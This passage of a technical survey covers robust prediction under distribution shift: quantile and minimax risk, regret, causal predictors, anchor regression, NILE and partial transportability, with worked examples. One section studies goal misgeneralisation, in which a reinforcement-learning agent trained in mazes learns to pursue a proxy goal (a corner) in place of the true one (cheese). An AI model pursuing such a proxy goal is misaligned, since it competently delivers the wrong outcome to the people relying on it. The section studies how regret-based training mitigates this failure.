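| 1 | No bound | 0 | 1 |

The user therefore chooses a probability, which is easier to interpret than a bound on shifts or a penalty strength. Estimating the quantile is harder, because data from ten hospitals contain almost no direct information about outcomes that occur in one hospital out of a hundred. Eastwood and colleagues smooth the distribution of the training risks so that it extends beyond the largest risk observed. How far it extends depends on the smoothing rule, which amounts to an assumption about rare environments. As α approaches 1, the smoothed quantile favours predictors with equal risks across the training environments, and under further conditions the method recovers the causal predictor. Eastwood and colleagues also prove, without any assumption about the type of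 shift, that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of observations in each grow.

The bound does not limit the risk in the remaining environments, so at α = 0.9, one hospital in ten could have an arbitrarily high risk. The bound also depends on new environments resembling the training environments as a group, which is doubtful for the insurer whose customers change their behaviour after seeing the premiums.

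### When the worst environment is only the noisiest

All these methods compare risks between environments, but part of each risk is noise that no predictor can remove. Let X have variance 1, with Y = X + noise of variance 1 in one environment and Y = −X + noise of variance 9 in the other. The predictor bX has the risks

(1 − b)² + 1 and (1 + b)² + 9.

The second risk is the larger one for every b above −2, and it is smallest at b = −1. Minimising the worst-case risk therefore gives the regression line of the noisy environment alone. Subtracting the lowest achievable risk in each environment leaves regrets of (1 − b)² and (1 + b)², and minimising the larger regret gives b = 0.

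| Slope b | Risk, first environment | Risk, second environment | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 13 | 13 | 4 |

If the noise in the second environment had variance v, minimax risk would choose b = (1 − v)/4 for v between 1 and 5, and b = −1 for any larger v. The relation between X and Y does not depend on v, and minimax regret gives b = 0 for all these values of v. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, prove more generally that the best predictor for the noisiest environment is also minimax for the risk if it has its largest risk in that environment.

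Which criterion is better depends on the purpose. Changing b from 0 to −1 lowers the largest risk from 10 to 9 but raises the other from 2 to 5. This change may be right if large errors harm patients and the noisy hospital's patients already bear most of the harm. It seems wrong if the aim is to learn a relation that will be useful in a third hospital.

Freni and colleagues also consider the negative reward, which subtracts the risk of always predicting 0 from a model's risk, whereas regret subtracts the lowest achievable risk. Like regret, it doesn't depend on the noise, but minimising its worst case favours predictions closer to 0. If the two slopes were 1 and 3, minimising the worst regret would give a slope of 2, and minimising the worst negative reward would give a slope of 1.

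For all three criteria, the largest value over mixtures of the training environments equals the largest value in any single training environment. Freni and colleagues prove this for regret, for which it was not previously known. One predictor for the whole mixture cannot do better than separate predictors for each part. The lowest achievable risk in the mixture is therefore at least the weighted average of the lowest achievable risks in its parts, so the regret in the mixture is at most the weighted average of the regrets in its parts.

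If the covariate distribution never changes, the guarantee for regret extends beyond mixtures to every environment whose regression function is a weighted average of the training regression functions, whatever its noise. In the example, b = 0 has a regret of at most 1 for every true slope between −1 and 1, but a regret of 9 for a true slope of 3. Minimising the worst-case risk gives no such guarantee, because a new environment can be noisier than all the training environments.

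For shifts of the laboratory reading in the small model, the two criteria agree, because the lowest achievable risk is 0.5 whatever the shift.

### Forests that minimise the largest risk

Freni and colleagues apply these criteria to random forests, which average the predictions of many regression trees. A tree divides the space of covariates into regions and predicts a constant in each. Their recommended method grows the trees as usual, then changes the constants to minimise the largest risk across the training environments. This second step is a convex problem, so finding the minimum does not depend on the starting point, as it can when training a neural network.

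In a simulation with three environments whose regression lines had different slopes, the method reduced the largest mean squared error from 24.9 to 16.8, close to the lowest possible value of 16.6. The average error rose from 12.8 to 13.7. When the environments were identical, the method did about as well as an ordinary forest.

They also predicted median house values in the 25 largest counties of California from 1990 census data. They divided the counties into five neighbouring groups, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. The table shows the largest mean squared error in the five test counties.

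| Test group | Ordinary forest | Forest minimising the largest risk | Group DRO with a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.351 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.919 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 1.005 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 1.366 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.768 |

The new forest did better than the ordinary one in four groups, significantly in three, and in 126 of 200 random sets of five test counties. The theorem doesn't explain these gains, because the test counties are not mixtures of the training counties. A plausible explanation is that some counties are hard to predict for similar reasons, so prioritising hard training counties helps with hard test counties. That would also fit the result for group II, where errors are relatively small and the ordinary forest did better. Group DRO minimises the same worst-case loss as the new forest but did worse than the ordinary forest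 in every group, so the type of model mattered at least as much as the objective.

### An agent that pursues the wrong goal

Regret is also useful when the learner is an agent that chooses actions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In one of their tasks, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in nearly all training mazes, so going to the corner (the proxy goal) works almost as well as going to the cheese (the true goal). If the cheese is elsewhere after training, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner still navigates competently, but to the wrong place. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

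A maze is distinguishing if some behaviour that is ideal for the proxy goal earns a total reward for the true goal that is more than C below the maximum. In the other mazes, any behaviour that is ideal for the proxy goal is also ideal for the true goal. Suppose a share α of the training mazes and a larger share β of the later mazes are distinguishing, and total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

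Ordinary training maximises the average reward over the training mazes, but in practice it finds only an approximately optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions). Suppose training can return any policy within ε of the best average. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in the distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can therefore return a policy that pursues the proxy goal and later loses more than βC on average. With α = ε = 0.01, C = 0.5 and β = 1, the average loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 afterwards.

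Now suppose an adversary chooses the mazes to maximise the agent's regret. Because the agent sees the whole maze, one policy can be optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has an average regret of at most ε under every distribution of mazes, including the later one. With ε = 0.01, its average regret is at most 0.01 whatever the value of β.

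The two objectives differ only because optimisation is approximate. If every maze occurs in training with some positive probability, a policy that maximised the average reward exactly would also be optimal in every maze. The first theorem shows only that a bad policy can count as nearly optimal. Whether training finds that policy depends on which behaviour is easier to learn.

If the adversary is also approximate but always comes within η of the largest regret, the bound becomes ε + η. It is a more serious problem if the agent cannot see which environment it is in, like a doctor who doesn't know how far the laboratory reading has shifted. For shifts with c² ≤ 2, the lowest worst-case regret of a linear predictor is 0.25. The general bound then allows an additional regret of 0.25 in hospitals with exact instruments, where the minimax predictor has a regret of 0.125.

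Maximising the worst-case reward instead of minimising the worst-case regret does not solve the problem. In a maze where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy has a reward of 0. An adversary that minimises reward can always choose such a maze, and the agent learns nothing from it. Regret in such a maze is also 0, so an adversary that maximises regret chooses mazes where the agent could do better. In regression, subtracting unavoidable noise from the loss has the same effect.

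### How close training comes to the theorem

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three grid-world tasks: the one with cheese in the corner, one where the cheese usually lay on a dish, and one where the mouse collected keys to open chests. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Agents given ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes pursued the proxy goal until that share reached about 10% in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task.

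The regret-based methods keep a collection of mazes where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on those more often. In the corner task, all of them learned the true goal at a share of 1%, and some at lower shares. The most capable version, ACCEL, also creates variants of the mazes in its collection. When it could calculate the best possible reward in each maze exactly, it was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero.

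The best possible reward usually can't be calculated outside simple mazes, so the practical versions estimated it as the highest reward the agent had obtained in that maze. In the key task this estimate was often too low, because the distinguishing mazes had few chests and the agent rarely did well in them by chance. The adversary then underestimated the regret in those mazes, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

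If the two goals did not differ in any training maze, the methods could only repeat the mazes they had, and the agent learned the proxy goal. ACCEL avoided this when its edits could move the cheese and so create mazes where the goals differed. The guarantee therefore requires a simulator that can generate such situations and a reward that is correct in them.

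## What can training data not reveal about new interventions?

If the cheese is in the corner in every training maze, an agent cannot learn from those mazes whether the true goal is the cheese or the corner. Regression has the same limit because the minimax predictor depends on the causal model, and several causal models that imply different minimax predictors may fit the training data equally well.

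In the small model, the laboratory reading X2 is an effect of severity. An alternative model introduced earlier has the same training distribution, but in it X2 is a cause of severity and the causal function is (X1 + X2)/2. More patients from that distribution would not help the doctor choose between the two models. If the reading can shift by any c with c² ≤ 10, the predictor X1 + w(X2 − X1) has a worst-case risk of (1 − w)² + 11w² in the small model and 12(1/2 − w)² + 1/2 in the alternative.

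| Weight w | Worst-case risk if X2 is an effect | Worst-case risk if X2 is a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 0.92 | 2.58 |
| 7/24 | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 0.5 |

The first row shows the best linear predictor for the small model, and the last row shows the best one for the alternative. The middle row shows the best compromise, but in each model its worst-case risk is 0.52 above the lowest possible value.

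Christiansen and colleagues turn this into a definition. A training distribution and a class of models admit distribution generalisation to a set of interventions if, for every ε > 0, a single function comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case risk in each model of the class that reproduces the training distribution. In the example, no linear function does this for any ε below 0.52, so distribution generalisation fails if the class contains both models. The definition assumes that the training distribution is known exactly, so a larger training sample cannot fix a failure.

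### Conditions for finding a minimax predictor

Christiansen and colleagues give sufficient conditions, which depend on what the interventions act on and how far they move the covariates. The interventions may act on the covariates themselves or on exogenous variables, which influence the covariates from outside the system, like the anchor in anchor regression. They may also keep the covariates inside their training support, the region of values that the training distribution can produce, or move them outside it.

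| Interventions act on | Covariates afterwards | What the data and assumptions must determine |
|---|---|---|
| Covariates | Inside the training support | The causal function on the support |
| Covariates | Partly outside | The causal function on the support and how it continues outside |
| Exogenous variables | Inside the training support | The causal function on the support and the effect of the exogenous variables on the covariates |
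| Exogenous variables | Partly outside | All three |

Among interventions on the covariates, either at least one must also remove the hidden confounding, or all must preserve it. An intervention preserves the confounding if the hidden variables affect the covariates only through the same term as in training. Shift interventions are the main example.

In the first row of the table, if one intervention removes the confounding, the causal function is minimax by the earlier result, so knowing it on the support is enough. If all the interventions are shifts, the causal function is usually not minimax, but we can use it to calculate the predictor that is. In the small model, a doctor who knows that the causal function is X1 can compute NY = Y − X1 for every patient and see how it relates to the reading. The doctor can then work out the joint distribution of severity and the covariates after any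 shift, and from that the risk of every predictor.

The main task is therefore to identify the causal function, but a single unshifted Gaussian dataset does not determine it, as the two models above illustrate. Exogenous variables can help under the conditions given earlier for two-stage least squares. Without them, assumptions about the noise are sometimes enough, such as that it is non-Gaussian.

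Not all of these conditions are necessary. In linear models, anchor regression finds the minimax predictor for bounded shifts of the anchor even when the data do not determine the causal coefficients. Knowing the causal function is also unnecessary if the exogenous variable is a label such as the hospital and all future patients come from hospitals in the training data. This does not extend to new hospitals, which can move the covariates outside their training support.

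### A policy that depends on an unrecorded symptom

Even a known causal function and unlimited data are not enough if the interventions can use hidden variables in a new way. Christiansen and colleagues prove this with a model that resembles the earlier example of a doctor who sets doses according to an unrecorded symptom. With a causal coefficient of 1, its equations are

X := A + H/σ + NX,  Y := X + H/σ + NY.

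X is the dose, A is an exogenous variable such as a hospital guideline, and H is the symptom, with standard deviation σ. All the other noises have variance 1. H/σ always has variance 1, so the training distribution of A, X and Y does not depend on σ. An analyst can use A to determine the causal coefficient, but cannot learn σ from any amount of this data.

Now a new policy sets the dose equal to the symptom, X := H. The predictor bX then has error (1 − b)H + H/σ + NY and risk ((1 − b)σ + 1)² + 1.

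| σ | Risk of X | Risk of 2X | Best slope | Its risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.81 | 11 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 82 | 1.1 | 1 |

Each row fits the training data perfectly. The causal predictor X is never the best, but its risk is always 2. For every other slope, the risk can be arbitrarily large, depending on σ. A cautious analyst would therefore choose the causal predictor, even though it isn't minimax for any single σ. The policy violates the condition on confounding because it neither makes the dose independent of the symptom nor keeps the symptom's original influence on the dose.

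### Leaving the training support

Suppose every patient in training has an exposure between −2 and 2, and the data determine the causal function on that range. After a factory accident, some patients have an exposure of 3. If the causal function can be any continuous function, its value at 3 can be anything, because a continuous curve can change arbitrarily fast beyond 2. Christiansen and colleagues prove that distribution generalisation then fails for any set of interventions that meets the condition on confounding and extends the support by more than isolated points or thin slices. For every candidate predictor and every number c, there is a model with the same training distribution under which the predictor's worst-case risk exceeds the lowest possible worst-case risk by at least c.

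In the small model, exposure is Gaussian, so its support is the whole real line and the theorem does not apply. In practice this makes little difference. In a sample of 1,000 patients, the chance that any exposure is below −4 or above 4 is about 6%, so the data contain almost no information about the causal function there.

Prediction outside the support therefore requires assuming that the causal function belongs to a class in which any two functions that agree on the support also agree elsewhere. Linear functions form such a class if the training covariates vary in every direction, which is why the examples with linear predictors could cover shifts of any size. Another option is to enlarge the support by collecting or creating data. Christiansen and colleagues interpret data augmentation, such as adding rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the training images, as a way to do this.

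A weaker assumption limits the slope of the function to at most K. Two such functions that agree on the support differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ from it, since one can rise while the other falls. If every intervention removes the confounding, the excess worst-case risk of any such function that is correct on the support is at most (2Kδ)² = 4K²δ². If only some interventions remove it, the bound increases by 4Kδ times the standard deviation of the noise in Y. With K = 1 and noise of variance 1, the two bounds are 0.04 and 0.44 at δ = 0.1, and 1 and 3 at δ = 0.5. For shifts, which preserve the confounding, the bound is 3.32 at δ = 0.1. These figures may be too pessimistic, since Christiansen and colleagues leave open how close the bounds are to the true excess.

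Training data do not show how an exogenous variable affects the covariates at values it never took in training. In the earlier example with X := A + H + NX and Y := X + 2H + NY, the anchor A was always 1 or −1 in training. Anchor regression, with slope 1.29, had a lower risk than the causal slope of 1 when A was set to 1.8, but that calculation assumed that the effect of A on X stays linear. If A = 1.8 instead raised X by 10, the risk of the slope 1.29 would be 12.4, while the causal slope would keep its risk of 5. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if this effect can be any continuous function and there is hidden confounding, every function except the causal one can do arbitrarily badly, even when the causal function is known to be linear. They conclude that anchor regression extends to nonlinear models only under strong restrictions on how the anchor affects the covariates.

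### Continuing the function in a straight line

Christiansen and colleagues also propose a method, NILE ("nonlinear intervention-robust linear extrapolator"), that makes one such assumption explicit. It assumes that the causal function is a smooth curve within the observed range of X and continues from each end as a straight line with the slope it has there. Like two-stage least squares, it needs an exogenous variable A.

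NILE builds the curve from 50 flexible pieces called splines and chooses their coefficients to minimise the sum of

- the squared residuals,
- λ times the squared part of the residuals that a smooth function of A explains, and
- a penalty for curvature.

The first two terms resemble the objective of anchor regression. The residuals of the true causal function are unrelated to A, so a large λ pushes the estimate towards that function. NILE uses the smallest λ at which a statistical test no longer detects a relation between the residuals and A. This λ is zero if ordinary regression already passes the test, and otherwise the estimate moves away from ordinary regression only as far as needed to pass.

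In simulations with 200 observations each, λ averaged 0.015 without hidden confounding and 5.1 under the strongest confounding. When there was confounding and an exogenous variable clearly affected X, NILE had a lower worst-case risk outside the training range than ordinary regression that also extrapolated in straight lines. It also did better there than a nonparametric instrumental-variables method with no rule for extrapolation, though that method was slightly more accurate inside the range. However, all the true functions in these simulations continued in straight lines outside the training range, as NILE assumes. NILE also needs a lot of computation when there are more than a few covariates.

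If the true function is x² everywhere and the training range is −2 to 2, the line from the upper end has slope 4 and misses the curve by (x − 2)². The squared error adds 1 to the risk at x = 3 and 81 at x = 5. Both continuations fit the training data equally well, so the data cannot reveal this error.

### Directions that never shifted

Linear models are assumed to stay linear outside the range of the training data, but the data may still leave some coefficients undetermined. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang work out which ones in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. They assume that the covariates in environment e are X = Aₑ + η, where Aₑ is that environment's shift, and that Y = βᵀX + ξ. Hidden confounders can make the noises η and ξ correlated, but their joint distribution is the same in every environment. One reference environment has no shift.

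The average product of X and Y in the reference environment depends on both the causal coefficients β and the correlation between the noises. In environment e, the same average has an extra term, Sₑβ, where Sₑ is the second-moment matrix of the shift. Subtracting the reference average from the average in e leaves Sₑβ, which determines β only along directions in which the covariates shifted.

In the small model, let G = X2 − X1 be the gap between reading and exposure, so that the predictors X1 + w(X2 − X1) become X1 + wG. The causal coefficients of X1 and G are 1 and 0, or 1 and 1/2 in the alternative model, where X2 is a cause. If only exposure shifts in training, the reading moves with it and the gap keeps its distribution. The data then determine the coefficient of X1 but give no information about the coefficient of G. If a later shift moves the reading alone, the gap changes, and the doctor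 has to predict in a direction that never shifted in training.

Kostin and colleagues propose to judge a predictor by its worst-case risk over all interventions in the set and over all models that fit the training data. For a coefficient vector b, this worst-case robust risk is

γ′(κ + ‖Rᵀb‖)² + γ(β_S − b)ᵀM(β_S − b) + R₀(b).

The last term, R₀(b), is the risk in the reference environment. The middle term covers new shifts in directions that also shifted in training. In this term, β_S is the part of β that the data determine, the matrix M describes the directions and relative sizes of the shifts, and γ is their strength. If these are the only shifts, the formula gives the guarantees of anchor regression and DRIG, and the lowest achievable risk levels off as γ grows.

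The first term covers the unseen directions. Rᵀb contains the predictor's weights on these directions, γ′ bounds the mean squared size of the shifts there, and κ is the largest possible length of the undetermined part of β. A shift of size v in an unseen direction changes Y by the true coefficient times v, and the prediction by the predictor's weight times v. The data do not determine even the sign of the true coefficient. In the worst case, the vector of true coefficients has length κ and points opposite to the vector of weights, so the mismatch is κ plus the length of the weight vector.

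The user has to supply κ indirectly, by choosing an upper bound on the length of the whole vector β. Without this bound, every predictor has infinite worst-case robust risk.

In the small model, suppose the coefficient of G is known to lie between −1 and 1, so κ = 1, and the gap can shift with strength γ′ = 4. The first term is then 4 × 1.5² = 9 for the all-features predictor, which has w = 0.5, and 4 × 1² = 4 for the causal predictor, which has w = 0. The middle term is zero because both predictors give X1 its correct coefficient. Adding the reference risks of 0.5 and 1 gives totals of 9.5 for the all-features predictor and 5 for the causal predictor. The table shows the same calculation for other strengths and includes the best weight for each.

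| Strength γ′ | w = 0.5 | w = 0 | Best w | Risk at the best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

For every fixed predictor, the risk grows linearly with the strength of the unseen shifts. The best weight falls as the strength rises and reaches zero at γ′ = 1. Kostin and colleagues prove in general that the best predictor ignores the unseen directions once the unseen shifts are strong enough. Its risk still grows by κ² for each unit of strength. Ignoring a direction avoids giving it a weight with the wrong sign, but Y itself may still respond to the shift.

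In the small model, Y does not respond to a shift of the gap, and the true risk of X1 stays at 1. The other 4 in the total of 5 comes from not knowing this. One training environment in which the reading shifted would determine the coefficient of G and remove the first term for such shifts.

Anchor regression does not help in this example because it gives the same weight as ordinary least squares, w = 0.5, when the anchor moves only exposure. The worst-case robust risk of both methods grows by 1.5² = 2.25 per unit of strength, compared with 1 for the best predictor.

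### A test on gene expression

Kostin and colleagues compared methods on measurements of gene activity in single human cells from an experiment that suppressed one gene at a time. They took 28 genes that were always active in unaltered cells and predicted each one using the three genes most strongly related to it as covariates.

The training data for each problem combined 10,691 unaltered cells with only 20 cells in which one of the three covariate genes had been suppressed. Each covariate gene was used in turn as the suppressed gene in training. The test data mixed other cells with the same gene suppressed and cells with one of the other two covariate genes suppressed, with the latter making up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the total. To vary the strength of the shift, the experimenters first included only test cells in which the suppressed gene's activity was closest to normal, then added cells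 further from normal step by step.

When all the test cells had the alteration seen in training, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. Once some cells had an unseen alteration, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the predictor that minimises the worst-case robust risk did best. Its advantage grew with the share of unseen alterations. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance methods rose considerably.

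The small model with the added scan X3 suggests why protection against one shift would make a predictor worse than least squares under another. If the reading X2 shifts strongly in training, anchor regression with a large γ drops it and relies more on the scan, so its predictor approaches (X1 + X3)/2. If the scan then shifts by 2, the risk is 1.5, compared with 0.78 for the all-features predictor. The three covariate genes may replace one another in the same way.

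The ranking may depend on the settings. Anchor regression, DRIG and the new method all used γ = 50, and the new method also used κ = 1. With γ closer to 1, anchor regression would have behaved more like least squares and lost some of its advantage on the familiar alteration. Still, the theory predicted the change in ranking, which is encouraging because the equations of real cells are unlikely to be linear.

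### Bounding the risk with a causal graph

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, assume a causal graph instead of the linear equations and limit on the coefficients that Kostin and colleagues assume. The graph shows which variables influence which, where hidden confounders may be present, and which variables' mechanisms may differ between each training domain (what the other papers call an environment) and the new one. The mechanisms can have any form. The task, partial transportability, is to find an upper bound on a quantity in the new domain, such as a classifier's error, that holds for every set of causal models compatible with the graph and the training data.

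If all variables take finitely many values, bounding a classifier's worst-case error becomes a finite optimisation problem. For example, with a binary covariate X, a binary target Y and a hidden variable that may influence both, every person belongs to one of eight types. Each type combines a value of X with one of four ways for Y to respond to X: always 0, always 1, equal to X, or opposite to X. The unknowns are the shares of these types in each domain. The shares must reproduce the training data, and some sums of shares must be equal across domains with a common mechanism. Maximising the classifier's error under these constraints gives the tightest possible bound.

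In one of the paper's examples, the new domain has the same mechanism for Y as the first training domain and the same mechanism for X as the second. According to the equations, a classifier that predicts the opposite of X is wrong for 9.5% of people in the first domain and 5.5% in the second. It could still be wrong for 91% in the new domain, because the data are also compatible with X having no effect on Y. In that case, Y would be 1 for 23% of people in the new domain, as in the first, and X would be 1 for 14%, as in the second. If the hidden variable links the two mechanisms so that the 14% all fall among the 23%, then X and Y are both 1 for 14% of people and both 0 for 77%, and the classifier is wrong for all of them.

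Because the number of types grows very quickly with the number of variables, Jalaldoust and colleagues also represent each mechanism by a neural network. Any two domains share the network for a mechanism that the graph marks as unchanged between them. Training fits the networks to data from the training domains while adjusting the new domain's free mechanisms to maximize the classifier's error.

They then use this search to train a classifier, in a procedure called causal robust optimisation (CRO):

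1. Start with any classifier.
2. Search for a compatible new domain in which its error is as high as possible.
3. Generate data from that domain and add them to a collection.
4. Retrain the classifier to minimise its largest error over all the datasets in the collection, as in group DRO.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the search finds no domain that is noticeably worse than those in the collection.

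With unlimited data, CRO produces a minimax classifier over all the domains that the graph and the training data allow. Unlike ordinary group DRO, it is not limited to mixtures of the training domains.

The guarantee depends on step 2 finding the worst domain, and a neural search may miss it. In the binary example, CRO returned the classifier that predicts the opposite of X and estimated its worst-case error at about 18%, but the calculation above gives a compatible domain where its error is 91%. A low estimate from the search is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a high one shows that the assumptions allow a harmful domain.

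CRO did better in an example where the best classifier uses an effect of the target, Y. Ten causes and a hidden variable determine Y, and predicting Y from the causes alone is wrong 20% of the time in every domain. Another covariate, Z, copies Y in 90% of cases and otherwise copies a covariate W, whose mechanism may change. Predicting Y from Z is therefore wrong at most 10% of the time, and CRO selected this predictor.

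Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested the methods on Coloured MNIST, with a graph in which only the way colour depends on the label can change. The search gave these estimates of the worst-case error:

| Classifier | Estimated worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.95 |
| Group DRO | 0.90 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.65 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 0.25 |
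| CRO | About 0.25 |

CRO needed only a few rounds. The first domain it generated linked green almost perfectly to label 1, so the retrained classifier relied on colour and had a worst-case error close to 1. The next domain linked red to label 1 instead. To do well on both, the classifier had to ignore colour and use the shape of the digit, which lowered its worst-case error to about 0.25, the best possible.

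Jalaldoust and colleagues caution that the comparison is not direct, since only CRO received the graph. The graph identifies colour as the unreliable feature, which the other methods had to infer from two training environments. The network that generates the images also requires the colour of every training image. With that information, group DRO could have used the four combinations of label and colour as its groups, and its worst-case error would probably have been much lower than 0.90.

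## What happens when hidden causes of the target change?

The guarantees for the causal predictor assume that the equation of the target stays the same and that its unobserved causes keep their distribution. A new hospital can easily violate the assumption about unobserved causes. Suppose that poverty, H, raises both a patient's exposure X and the severity Y of the illness, but no hospital records it:

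X := H + NX,  Y := X + H + NY,

where H, NX and NY are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. This is the earlier example of an unobserved parent, where the causal coefficient of X is 1 and regression gives 1.5. The error of the predictor bX is

Y − bX = (2 − b)H + (1 − b)NX + NY,

so its risk is 2 for b = 1 and 1.5 for b = 1.5.

If a factory leak raises everyone's exposure by c, the error changes by (1 − b)c. The causal predictor's risk stays at 2, while the risk of 1.5X becomes 1.5 + c²/4, so the causal predictor is better once c² exceeds 2. If the doctor instead moves to a poorer district, where the mean of H is higher by m, the error changes by (2 − b)m. The causal predictor's risk becomes 2 + m² and the risk of 1.5X becomes 1.5 + m²/4, so the non-causal predictor has the lower risk for every m.

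| Slope b | Risk in training | X shifted by 2 | Mean of H moved by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (causal) | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1.5 (regression) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

If the mean of H can move by any amount, only b = 2 has a finite worst-case risk. Guarding against large changes in poverty therefore requires moving the slope away from the causal value, but guarding against leaks requires moving it closer. Which slope is better depends on the source of the shift, and records of exposure alone are not enough to identify that source. If c = m, the leak and the move to a poorer district produce the same distribution of X, but the best predictor is 1.5X − c/2 after the leak and 1.5X + m/2 in the poorer district.

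When the mean m of H differs between hospitals, no set of covariates is invariant, because the mean of Y depends on m both without covariates (2m) and given X (1.5X + m/2). Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, observed what may be the same problem in the Washington bicycle data. With each day as an environment, invariant causal prediction returned the empty set every time, so it could only predict a constant. Its mean squared error was 47.4, compared with 35.1 for least squares.

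### The case for environment-specific relations

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that shifts in hidden confounders explain why ordinary training often matches or beats methods designed for new environments. In their model, the environment E changes the distribution of a hidden variable that affects both the covariates and the target. They judge a prediction Ŷ by its mutual information with the target, I(Y; Ŷ), which is the number of bits of information that Ŷ contains about Y. Their main theorem covers covariates that are all causes of Y or all effects of Y:

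I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ).

Here φ(X) stands for the features the model computes. The first term is the information they contain about Y within each environment, and the second is the part of their information that the prediction does not use. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model should learn environment-specific relations as well as invariant ones.

The equation is not true in general. When the covariates are causes of Y, the proof uses the inequalities I(φ(X); E | Y) ≥ I(φ(X); E) and I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | φ(X)). But the chain rule for mutual information gives

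I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ(X)) = I(φ(X); E) − I(φ(X); E | Y),

so both inequalities can hold only if both are equalities. The poverty example violates this. Let the mean of H vary between hospitals as a Gaussian with variance 2, and let both the feature and the prediction be X, which makes the last term of the theorem zero. X then contains 1 bit of information about Y within each hospital and 1.5 bits across all hospitals, whereas the theorem requires the two to be equal.

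Mutual information also cannot rank the predictors in the table, since X, 1.5X and 2X all contain the same information about Y. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that an always-wrong binary classifier has the highest possible mutual information.

Their advice can still be right. Suppose the training hospitals differ only in poverty. A hospital's mean exposure x̄ then equals its mean of H, and the predictor 1.5X + x̄/2 has risk 1.5 in every hospital. Reddy and colleagues use a similar approach in a simulation where regression on X alone gets the sign of X's effect wrong. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment corrects the sign.

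After a leak, however, this rule adds c/2 where it should subtract c/2. Its risk becomes 1.5 + c², which is higher than the risk of using 1.5X unadjusted. To use an environment-specific relation safely, the doctor has to know which variable moved or have other data to infer it from.

Zuo and Wang consider linear models where interventions shift means or add noise, and give a condition under which unlabelled covariates are enough to choose the best set of covariates. The condition is that any two interventions that change the means and covariances of the covariates in the same way also have the same effect on the mean of Y and its covariances with the covariates. A hidden cause can break this condition. In the poverty example, raising the variance of either H or NX from 1 to 3 gives X a variance of 4, but the best slope is 1.75 if H changed and 1.25 if NX changed.

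Extrapolation is another danger. Zuo and Wang predicted log income in US states with a linear model whose coefficients all depended on a summary of the state's covariates. With a simple fixed summary, the model's mean squared error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for least squares, because Alaska's summary was far outside the training range. With a learned summary, the average error over states was 0.613, slightly below the 0.617 of least squares. On the bicycle data, where the same kind of model had only four coefficients to adapt and hundreds of training days, it had the lowest error, 30.4.

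### The evidence from real data

Reddy and colleagues compared methods on tabular tasks such as predicting income and hospital readmission. XGBoost, an ordinary method that combines many decision trees, had the highest accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in new environments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 83.6 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 72.3 |
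| Invariant risk minimisation | 71.2 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 59.7 | 63.1 |

These figures are averages over five random choices of settings, and averaging lowers the scores of methods that need careful tuning. After tuning on five datasets, group DRO reached 79.6% in new environments and the ordinary network reached 80.9%, while invariant risk minimisation stayed at 65.5%.

They also varied the covariates, using the groups from an earlier comparison on 16 tasks. XGBoost's accuracy in new environments was 69.9% with only the clearly causal covariates, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones added, and 77.0% with all covariates. Nearly all the gain came from covariates that may well be causes, so there is little support for the idea that non-causal proxies explain it.

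Their evidence that hidden confounders shift in these datasets is also weak. They estimate I(Y; E | X), which measures how much the relation between covariates and target changes, at 2.06 for the income data. The target is whether income exceeds a threshold, and nothing can contain more than 1 bit of information about a yes-or-no variable.

### Proxies for the hidden cause

A proxy is an observed variable that depends on the hidden cause. Suppose the hospital can look up a deprivation score for each patient's postcode, P := H + NP, where NP is independent noise with variance 1. The best predictor in training is then (4X + P)/3, and its risk after the mean of H moves by m is 1.33 + m²/9. With k scores of this kind, each with its own noise, the risk is

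1 + 1/(k + 2) + m²/(k + 2)².

For m = 2, the risk falls from 2.5 without a score to 1.05 with 20 scores. Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where test error fell as they increased the number of proxies to 20 and as they made a single proxy less noisy. This improvement depends on the proxies staying reliable. If all 20 scores are 2 too high, the risk rises to 4.35, more than twice that of the causal predictor.

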